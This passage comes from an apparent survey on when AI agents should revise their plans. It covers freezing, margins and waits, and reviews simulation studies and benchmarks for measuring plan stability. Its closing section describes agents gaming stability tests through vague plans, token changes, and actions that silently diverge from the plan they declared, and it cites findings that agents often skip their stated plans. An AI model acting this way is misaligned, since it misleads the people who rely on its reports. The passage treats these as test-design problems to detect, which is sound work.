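The agent may then keep a plan that is worse than the best one by up to *m*. Unlike a penalty for each changed step, the margin also doesn't depend on the size of the revision, so a new plan that barely clears it can change every step. The agent has to score the old plan again at each review. If it uses the score from the day someone approved the plan, it may keep a plan that has since stopped working.

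A waiting time between revisions prevents bursts of changes but lets the agent respond immediately to the first piece of news. If that first response is poor, the agent has to wait before correcting it. Suppose an airline cancels a flight at 9:00, the agent books a replacement at 9:01, and a better one appears at 9:05. With a one-hour wait, the agent can't switch until 10:01, when the better seat may be gone.

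Waiting also slows some loops without ending them. Howard describes a robot that always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest danger score. Square A scores 0.1 and its best neighbour, B, scores 0.3. B's other neighbours score 0.4, so the robot returns to A and repeats the trip forever. A penalty of more than 0.3 for returning to the square it has just left would raise A's score above 0.4, and the robot would move to one of the other squares.

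An agent can record the assumptions behind its plan, such as "the venue is open on Thursday", and replan only when it observes something that contradicts one of them. This prevents unnecessary changes, such as a revision prompted by an unrelated newsletter, even if the model would write a different plan today. But the agent may misread the evidence, or it may not have recorded the assumption that turns out to be false. It can also miss opportunities, because a cheaper venue doesn't contradict any assumption.

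### What factory simulations found

*Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons* (Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu, 1987) reports simulations that varied how much of the schedule to freeze, how far ahead to plan, and whether to freeze by date or by order. Freezing up to half the planning horizon only marginally affected production and stock costs under a wide range of conditions.

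Freezing particular orders worked better than freezing a set number of periods. This may be because factories often place large orders at irregular intervals, so a two-week freeze might cover two orders or none.

*A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* reports simulations of five remedies:

- freezing part of the schedule
- charging the planner for changes
- combining orders only for the finished product, and ordering its components exactly as needed
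- keeping safety stock
- forecasting demand beyond the end of the plan, so that the last orders in it are less likely to change.

In simulations by Blackburn and colleagues, freezing the schedule and charging for changes did best under most conditions, while safety stock and ordering components as needed were not cost-effective. The simulations covered different lot-sizing methods, horizons, costs and product structures, but left out uncertain demand and uncertain deliveries. This favours freezing, because customers never stopped wanting what a frozen order was meant to supply. The results are good evidence against revising near-term orders just because the planner can now see another week ahead, but weaker evidence about what to do when an order falls through.

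### Waiting times in robots

Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, tested waiting times in robots and simulated vehicles. Their controller, BRACE, decides when to call a language model for a new plan. It allows a call if

trigger = 1, Δ ≥ *δ* and *κ* ≥ *ω*

A timer, a failure or a hazard can trigger replanning. The controller waits between calls to the planner and between plan changes, tracking the steps since the last call (Δ) and since the last change (*κ*). It can override both waits after repeated failures. Liu and colleagues also shortened the planner's input text to get faster responses.

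A real robot arm using BRACE succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts across two tasks, picking up fruit and pushing an object to a target, compared with 9 of 50 without BRACE. It also replanned less, about twice per attempt instead of three or four times. In a difficult simulated task where robots pass a shoe between them, BRACE raised the success rate from zero to 80%. Following the first plan without changing it also never succeeded. But the robots replanned more often with BRACE, 36.8 times per episode compared with 30.4, so fewer revisions can't explain this improvement. Faster answers may be part of the reason, since the share that missed a quarter-second deadline fell from 27.6% to 4.6%.

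Another experiment comes closer to isolating the waits. It used a simplified simulation in which agents fail if they keep changing plans or get stuck. This table shows the results when the controller reacted to the first sign of being stuck:

| Minimum steps between planner calls | Minimum steps before replacing a new plan | Success rate | Plan changes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.3% | 13.1 |
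| 3 | 0 | 81.7% | 21.7 |
| 0 | 2 | 75.0% | 23.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 78.3% | 20.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that modest waits reduce churn, but here the agents with no waits changed their plans least and succeeded most. Agents with waits got stuck 11 to 15 times per episode, while agents without waits never got stuck. The waits probably kept agents in situations they needed to leave, and getting out then took more revisions.

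Without BRACE, agents in this simulation succeeded 5% of the time and changed their plans 166 times per episode. The BRACE controller helped a great deal, but mostly by quickly detecting that an agent was stuck. When it was set to gather evidence over five steps, the success rate was below 7% at every setting.

### Two interruptions or 169

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, tested a contradiction rule in a cooking game. The agent and a partner share a kitchen, and neither should waste time on a job the other is already doing. The agent can see its partner's movements but has to guess which chore they belong to. It calculates how likely the partner's recent actions would be if its best guess, *ψ*, were right:

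*ℓ* = *P*(*a*₁ | *ψ*) × *P*(*a*₂ | *ψ*) × … × *P*(*a*ₖ | *ψ*)

It treats a value below 0.04 as a contradiction. For example, two actions that each had a probability of 15% give 0.0225. The agent checks this before it updates its guess. Otherwise the new guess might explain the surprising actions, and the agent would not notice that its current chore was based on the old guess.

The agent abandons its chore only if it was at least 65% sure of its old guess about what its partner was doing, that guess had stayed the same for three updates, and the agent had not interrupted itself in the last six steps. These conditions filter out noise, but an agent with no clear idea of what its partner is doing never interrupts itself. Because the threshold is fixed, a long run of fairly ordinary behaviour can also count as a contradiction. For example, ten actions with a probability of 70% each have a combined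 probability of 0.028.

Goel and colleagues compared this rule with replanning every ten steps, replanning when the partner finished a chore or picked up a relevant item, and replanning when a second language model advised it. The table shows average scores in an open kitchen, with the number of replans per episode in brackets.

| Chores that partners favoured or avoided | Contradiction | Every ten steps | Partner finishes or picks up an item | Second model |
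|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plating and washing | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43.0) | 1,510 (169.0) | 1,480 (119.0) |
| Chopping and cooking rice | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15.0) | 304 (50.4) | 403 (34.0) |
| Fetching mushrooms and rice | 1,420 (3.0) | 1,395 (51.0) | 1,370 (115.0) | 1,400 (98.0) |

With the first group of partners, the agent scored about as well with two interruptions as with 169, but it scored only 1,190 when it had the same information about its partner and couldn't interrupt a chore. With the second group, replanning every ten steps scored about 50% more than the contradiction rule. The contradiction rule scored highest in only three of nine combinations of kitchens and partners. Its main advantage is that it needs far fewer interruptions.

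The experiment also shows that agents can understand a change without acting on it. ProAgent, an earlier agent that doesn't interrupt its chores when its partner changes course, identified the partner's chore about as accurately as Goel and colleagues' agent. But in the open kitchen, ProAgent was about twice as likely as their agent to choose or continue an unsuitable chore despite knowing what its partner was doing.

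All the partners were computer programs, so the study didn't test whether people would find two interruptions easier to follow than 169, or whether they would change their own behaviour in response.

### When frequent updates help

*PilotRL* provides the clearest evidence for frequent updates. It tested a small language model on BabyAI, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent moves around rooms and handles objects.

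| Plan updated | Success rate | Average steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.2% | 15.8 |
| Every two steps | 62.6% | 18.2 |
| Every five steps | 53.3% | 24.5 |

With updates every five steps, tasks failed more often and took 55% longer than with updates at every step. The agent kept following plans based on old information, and its mistakes accumulated before the next update. If the agent had been trained with longer intervals instead of updates at every step, it might have learned to write plans that last.

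At each update in *PilotRL*, the model received its previous plan, kept the finished steps and could leave the others unchanged. The paper didn't measure how much the plans changed, so its results support frequent reviews of the plan more directly than frequent changes to it.

The agents in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* replanned only after a failure. They attempted 104 tasks on live websites and checked whether each part of the plan had worked. If a part still failed after several attempts, the agent had one chance to continue from the last success or write a new plan. Replanning helped agents complete more of their plans but made the plans less like a human's, especially when they were written in a formal planning language. For those plans, the share of human steps with an exact match fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and the share missing from the agent's plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. The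 agent may have already finished some of the missing steps.

The human plans were reference answers that no user had seen or relied on. A lower match with them suggests that people would find the new plans harder to predict, but nobody in the study had to redo any work. The study therefore shows a benefit of replanning after failure but does not measure most of the disruption it could cause users. It also used small models from 2025, and replanning helped one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, very little.

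### How far ahead to commit

An agent must also decide how much of its plan to commit to before it has seen everything the plan depends on. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, planning all the way to the goal reduced calls to the model without lowering the success rate much, but it usually led to more failed actions. When the agent had no useful statistics about hidden rooms, planning this way saved few calls and still caused many more failures.

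The agents treated likely facts almost as if they were certain. If there is an 83% chance that one room is west of another, a plan that relies on this will usually work. But if a plan relies on four independent guesses of that quality, there is only a 47% chance that all four are right.

Huang and colleagues also tried agents that planned to the goal at first and switched to shorter plans after a certain number of failed actions. When a language model wrote the plan directly, switching reduced failures and took nearly as few calls as planning to the goal every time. Switching worked less reliably when the model translated the problem for a separate planning program, and one version had more failures than either of the simpler methods.

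The researchers recommend long commitments where information is reliable and mistakes are easy to undo, such as clicking through a familiar website. For a laboratory procedure, where a wrong step could ruin the experiment, they recommend committing only to what the agent has observed. They have not yet tested this advice outside their two simulated environments.

### Why the results differ

The best interval between reviews depends on how often plans go wrong and what a review costs. Suppose a plan goes wrong *λ* times a day on average, each day spent on a wrong plan costs *c*, and each review costs *k*. If the agent reviews its plan every *T* days and always fixes what is wrong, the average daily cost is about

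*k*/*T* + *λcT*/2

as long as the plan rarely goes wrong more than once between reviews. The cost is lowest when

*T* = √(2*k*/(*λc*))

Suppose a review takes ten minutes of people's time, a plan goes wrong once every ten working days, and each day on a wrong plan wastes two hours. The agent should review the plan about every 1.3 days. If the plan goes wrong only once every 100 days, the best interval is about four days. The best interval approaches zero as the time needed for a review approaches zero.

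BabyAI is close to that last case. Nobody else relied on the agent's plan, and the success rate didn't account for the computing used, so the results reflected the benefits of each update and almost none of its drawbacks. Factories are very different because each change can affect suppliers and staff, and many revisions respond to small changes in a forecast.

The plans also differ in how much detail they contain. BabyAI plans can include individual moves such as turning left, which a new observation can easily make useless. The cooking agent committed to whole chores, while separate software worked out each movement. Each chore could last at most 30 steps, so the agent chose a chore at least 80 times in a 2,400-step episode, even if it interrupted itself only twice. Similarly, agents that work with people could keep the agreed dates and responsibilities stable while freely changing how they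 do their own part.

An agent that updates its plan every five steps makes important observations wait for the next update just as routine ones do. An agent that updates only when an observation contradicts its plan can ignore a hundred routine observations and respond immediately to the next one if it contradicts the plan. *PilotRL* compared only fixed intervals, so its results don't show that an agent with a good contradiction rule would do worse than one that updates at every step.

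In some tasks, replanning doesn't help. In one set of navigation tests, Liu and colleagues' agents succeeded 53.3% of the time whether they never replanned or replanned four or five times per episode.

### When the current plan is wrong or unsafe

The main objection to these rules is that they can keep an agent on a plan that has become wrong or dangerous. The evidence supports this concern. When eight simulated vehicles crossed an intersection, the average number of near-misses per episode rose from 24.7 without BRACE to 29.2 with it. The success rate did not show this difference, because every run succeeded without a collision. In separate runs with one, two and four vehicles, the smallest distance recorded was also slightly lower with BRACE. The intersection test had only ten runs per version, and BRACE also shortened the planner's input, so the waits may not be the cause.

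Under BRACE's basic formula, a plan change prompted by a hazard has to pass the same waits as one prompted by a routine timer, which is a clear weakness. The overrides that Liu and colleagues describe respond to repeated failures, but a vehicle may not survive the first one. Agents therefore need separate overrides for safety, for steps that have become impossible and for human instructions.

**Safety.** If continuing could cause serious harm, the agent should stop the dangerous step before it looks for a better plan. Stopping takes less time than replanning and may not require a new plan. But stopping at once can be unsafe, for example when a vehicle is halfway across a road or a money transfer is half finished, so the plan should include safe stopping points.

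**Infeasibility.** If a step can no longer work, the agent should repair the plan immediately, even during a frozen period or a wait. It can leave everything else frozen, so a cancelled flight is not a reason to move the next day's dinner. The agent also has to distinguish an impossible step from a temporary failure, such as a web page that didn't load. A limit on attempts helps. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, 10.4% of failures involved an agent repeating the same action more than three times.

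**A human's instruction.** If the person responsible for the task tells the agent to stop, it should stop without weighing how good the plan is. If they ask for a change, the new plan doesn't have to be better than the old one. The agent should still say who else the change affects, because the person giving the instruction may not know. It also needs to know who has the authority to give instructions, since text on a web page or in a stranger's email may look like an instruction.

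An agent could combine the overrides and the five rules as follows:

1. Check new information at every step, even when the plan may not change.
2. If continuing could cause serious harm, go to a safe stopping point and tell the people affected.
3. If the person responsible asks for a stop or a safe change, carry it out.
4. If a step has become impossible, repair the parts of the plan that depend on it.
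5. Otherwise, keep the plan unless an observation contradicts one of its assumptions or a regular review is due.
6. If the waiting time since the last revision isn't over, save the news until it is.
7. Look for a new plan that leaves the frozen period alone, and adopt it only if it beats the old one by the minimum margin.

The regular review in step 5 lets the agent look for better options that don't contradict anything. Reviews can be fairly far apart because urgent problems don't have to wait for them. If the news saved in step 6 later turns out to involve a danger or an impossible step, the override applies immediately.

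Overrides can also conflict. Howard describes a robot that keeps planning but never moves, because one rule forbids slightly risky squares, another penalises detours and a third discourages it from using energy to start. After a set time, an agent in this position should stop searching for a plan that satisfies every rule and ask a person for help.

If an agent can call any inconvenience an emergency, overrides will bring back the churn the rules were meant to prevent. The agent should record the reason for each override so that people can check whether it was justified. Frequent overrides may also mean that the waits are too long. Liu and colleagues examined 47 cases in which BRACE had blocked a request to replan. An override soon followed in 38 of them, including all 13 in which the agent had been protecting a new plan.

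## Testing agents for stability

A developer who gives an agent rules about replanning needs to test whether those rules make the agent easier to work with. Benchmarks, the standard tasks used to compare agents, mostly measure whether the agent finished the job, so they can miss problems along the way. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, robots reached their destination every time, although 85.5% of their requests for a new plan exceeded the 2.5-second limit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result. For people who depend on the agent, those measurements have to include how the plan changed.

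### What current benchmarks measure

Some studies directly measure how much of a plan stays the same after a revision, as Yuan and colleagues did for disrupted trips and He and colleagues did for corrected plans. *TripTide* (Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier travel benchmark, relies mostly on indirect measures. It pairs 1,000 trips with disruptions that affect one activity, one day or the whole trip. Half the travellers accept changes readily, and the other half want as few as possible.

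One of its measures, "preservation of intent", checks whether the new itinerary meets the traveller's requirements, so it measures success rather than change. Three others are meant to show how much the itinerary changed, but only one compares the two versions directly, by counting edits to the order of places. The other two score each itinerary separately, for example on how close its places are to public transport, and subtract one score from the other. On the transport measure, an itinerary with entirely different museums, equally close to stations, would count as unchanged.

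On five-day trips, GPT-4o changed the order of places by less than 2% on average. But it dealt with the disruption on only 82% of those trips, so some of its apparent stability may come from not changing plans when it should have. A smaller model, Phi-4-mini, responded to the disruption on every seven-day trip, yet only 3% of its new plans met all the requirements.

*Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) gave models new requirements one at a time and scored the share that the final plan met. It also tested whether models kept one commitment, by checking whether plans that had met the traveller's budget still met it after a later request. More plans went over budget than came back within it. When an optional restaurant preference conflicted with the budget, GPT-4o broke the budget in 59% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 62%. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

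In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made tools fail at chosen points in 400 tasks, using the same faults for every model. Some faults produced an error message, while others returned data in the right format with the wrong content. Even when warned that tools might fail, models recovered about 37 percentage points less often when there was no error message. The researchers also measured wasted effort as the share of tool calls beyond the shortest recovery, so an agent that uses eight calls when four would be enough scores 1 − 4/8, or 0.5. This measure treats all unnecessary calls alike, so booking a second flight counts the same as checking the weather twice.

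Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents during 165 web tasks to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. They measured success on the final request, the number of actions taken after the interruption and the amount of text the model produced. When a requirement was added, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on about 55% of tasks within 30 actions. The test includes the user who changed the request but nobody who had relied on the original.

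*Revisable by Design* (2026) comes closer to counting that kind of damage. It records how many earlier actions the agent discards after a request changes, and how many extra actions it takes to reverse or make up for them. The tools are simulated, so these counts cover the agent's clean-up work but not the work of anyone who received a booking that was later cancelled.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by repeating each task. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the score for that task is

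(2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs and 0.36 if it succeeds in four. It also scores 1 if it fails all five, so the score means little without the success rate. Each run starts afresh, so the test doesn't show whether an agent keeps a plan it has already shared. The predictability measures compare an agent's stated confidence with its results. A colleague could know that an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a report without knowing when it will arrive.

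| | Success | Consistency between runs | Commitments kept | Burden on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, as the share of the itinerary kept | No |
| Karmakar and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly, through changes to the order of places | No |
| Oh and colleagues | Yes | No | Budget and other requirements only | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No, only the agent's wasted calls |
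| Zou and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No, only the agent's extra work |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers the user's experience by using a language model to simulate travellers and rate their fatigue. It found that 18 models favoured workable but exhausting itineraries. However, the simulated ratings cover fatigue from taking the trip, not from following changes to the plan.

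*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 people sharing 400 web tasks with an agent. The standard tasks took 117 seconds on average, and people's own actions took 24 of those seconds, about 20%. The participants were directing the agent, and the study didn't include anyone else whose work depended on the agent.

### Disturbances that should not matter

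In a fuller test, the agent organises something for several people, such as a one-day training course. The tester prepares 100 of these tasks, each with a working plan, five simulated colleagues and ten promises. Each promise specifies who will receive what, and when. Every agent starts from the same plans, so none can gain an advantage by writing an easier one. Separate software records and timestamps every plan, message and action, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

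The first part measures unforced changes. The tester asks the agent to review its plan after events that make no difference to the task:

- nothing has happened
- the user has reworded the request
- the calendar lists the same appointments in a different order
- the agent has restarted
- an irrelevant newsletter has arrived.

The tester compares the plans, rather than the success rates that Rabanser and colleagues compared, and counts any change to a promise or to a step that other people can see. Generating new variations for each test, as they advise, also helps, because developers then can't train an agent to ignore one particular newsletter.

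Rare changes take many reviews to detect. If an agent makes no unforced changes in *n* independent reviews, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Thirty clean reviews therefore rule out only rates above about 10%, while 300 rule out rates above 1%. Even a 1% rate is a nuisance if the agent reviews its plan often. An agent that reviews its plan every ten minutes would make at least one unforced change on 38% of eight-hour days.

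### Damage in graded steps

Next, the tester cancels one booking in the plan, then two, four and eight, with each larger set including the smaller ones. Every test starts from the original plan, because differences between starting plans could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the cancellations. *TripTide* has three levels of disruption severity, but its main results compare trip lengths instead.

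The results go on a chart, with the smallest number of steps that had to change on the horizontal axis and the number the agent changed on the vertical axis. An agent that always finds the smallest repair produces a diagonal line. An agent that changes nine steps after losing one booking and 11 after losing eight is rewriting the plan even when the disruption is small. A sudden jump shows where an agent stops repairing the plan and starts again. A line that stays near zero may mean that the agent hasn't detected the damage.

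If finding the smallest repair for a large plan takes too long, the tester can use the smallest one that any agent or planning program found, although a smaller one might exist. The tester should also introduce some of the damage without an error message, as in Zhu and colleagues' test, to see both whether the agent checks its plan and how it repairs it.

The tester should compare agents on cases that both solve, as Yuan and colleagues did, so that an agent can't look stable by failing on the difficult ones. This can leave few cases. When Zou and colleagues compared interrupted and uninterrupted runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds of run succeeded on only 18 of the 165 tasks with an added requirement. Cases that both agents solve also tend to be easier, so the tester should separately list the cases that only one agent solved.

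### Results beside the success rate

Three further results show how the agent's changes reached other people.

- **Revisions per hour** counts the revisions the agent sent, including any that it later reversed.
- **Notice** runs from the arrival of the message to the old or new time of the step, whichever is earlier. If a message at 13:00 moves a meeting from 14:00 to 16:00, people have one hour's notice, because they would otherwise have set off for the 14:00 meeting. The tester should report the shortest notice as well as the median.
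- **Broken promises** include promises broken when a task fails. The tester should mark those that no workable plan could have kept.

Combining all this into one score would be a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but serious failures. In the same way, an average made up mostly of meeting times could hide a broken promise to a patient.

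The next table gives invented numbers for two agents that each organised the 100 training courses, with eight hours of preparation for each course.

| Invented results | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 94 | 88 |
| Unforced changes per 100 reviews | 12 | 1 |
| Average steps changed, on the 85 tasks both completed | 9 | 2.5 |
| Smallest possible average on those tasks | 2 | 2 |
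| Revisions per hour | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Median notice | 40 minutes | 3 hours |
| Promises broken, out of 1,000 | 190 | 80 |
| Other people's time spent on changes, per task | 150 minutes | 30 minutes |

Agent A completes six more tasks, but it takes up two extra hours of other people's time per task, or 200 hours over the whole test. That is about 33 hours for each additional completed task, which could be worthwhile if a failure meant cancelling a major conference, but not for an ordinary training course. A benchmark that reported only the first row would leave out this extra time and favour agent A.

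The difference in success may also be luck. Agent A completed nine tasks that agent B failed, and agent B completed three that agent A failed. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time.

### Repeating the test with people

Simulated colleagues can show that a message arrived an hour before a deadline, but not whether a person would read it or manage to rearrange their day. The last part of the test therefore uses real people with their own work to do. One prints the course materials, one arranges lunch and one organises transport for the speakers. Their pay depends partly on finishing that work, and they can't give the agent instructions.

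Twenty groups of three would spend half a day with each agent, much longer than the 15-minute sessions in the MIT studies of vehicle operators. Half the groups would start with agent A and half with agent B. Both agents would face equally difficult courses and the same kinds of disruption, but the details would differ so that people couldn't prepare for the second session. Researchers would measure how much of their own work people finished, how long they spent reading updates and how much they had to redo.

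To measure predictability directly, the researchers would also ask people several times in each session when they expected the agent's next piece of work, then compare their answers with when it arrived. One person's delay can affect the rest of the group, so the 60 participants would provide only 20 independent comparisons. That is enough to detect a large difference between the agents but probably not a small one.

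A separate person would supervise the agent, but the number of times they stepped in would be a poor measure of burden. Guo and colleagues found four styles of supervision. Some users rarely intervened, some intervened often, some made short corrections and handed control back, and others took over late and finished the task themselves. An agent with a hands-off supervisor could therefore cause the printer a lot of trouble without the supervisor ever stepping in.

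### Ways to cheat the test

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can improve reliability scores without fixing the underlying problems. An agent trained to score well on stability could learn to do the same.

**A vague plan.** "Sort out lunch this week" never needs changing, whatever the agent does. The test starts from a detailed plan, but an agent could make it vaguer at the first revision. The tester should therefore require a person, a result and a time window for every step that someone else relies on, and score each window by its width plus a penalty for missing it:

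score = width in hours + 10 × hours outside the window

Lower scores are better. Suppose lunch arrives at 12:30. A window from 9:00 to 17:00 scores 8, while one from 12:00 to 13:00 scores 1. A window from 11:00 to 12:00 misses by half an hour and scores 6, so a narrow window that is slightly wrong can still score better than a wide one that is right. With a penalty of 10, an agent gets the best average score by giving windows it expects to be right 80% of the time. A penalty of 40 raises this to 95%, which would suit people who need more certainty.

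**Unreported changes.** An agent can leave its written plan unchanged but do something else, even when it isn't trying to cheat. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan and then choose their actions one at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agents carried out the steps in order. On three of the four benchmarks, they did so in 12–45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Agents followed longer plans less often. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek V4 followed 73% of its shortest plans but 6% of those with more than ten steps.

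A tester can use the same kind of check, but it makes mistakes. The program's agreement with two human reviewers was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers' agreement with each other was only 0.35, so it can be hard to say whether an agent followed a plan. The program also allowed extra actions between steps, so it could miss an unplanned email or a second booking.

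Actions that affect other people are easier to check. The tester can compare every email, booking, payment and calendar change with the latest plan the agent shared, and count any mismatch as an unreported change. Unreported changes should carry a larger penalty than reported ones, or the agent will gain by hiding changes. If a reported change loses the agent 1 point and the check catches 40% of unreported changes, the penalty for each one caught must be above 2.5 points. A person should review the mismatches before the tester applies any penalty, because the check may also flag an honest agent.

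An agent can avoid all changes by keeping a plan that no longer works, or it can make a token change that doesn't solve the problem. Experts who reviewed plans for *TripTide* found examples of such token changes. In one, a traveller couldn't visit an attraction because it would be dark, so the agent replaced it with a trip to a zoo at 19:30.

To prevent this, separate software should check whether the plan still works after each disruption. If the plan no longer works, the agent gets no credit for stability until it has repaired the plan or correctly reported that no repair is possible. The tester should also record how long people kept relying on the failed plan. If a speaker cancels at 9:00 on Monday and the agent tells the printer at 9:00 on Wednesday, the printer has lost 48 hours of notice, even if the agent needed only one small revision.
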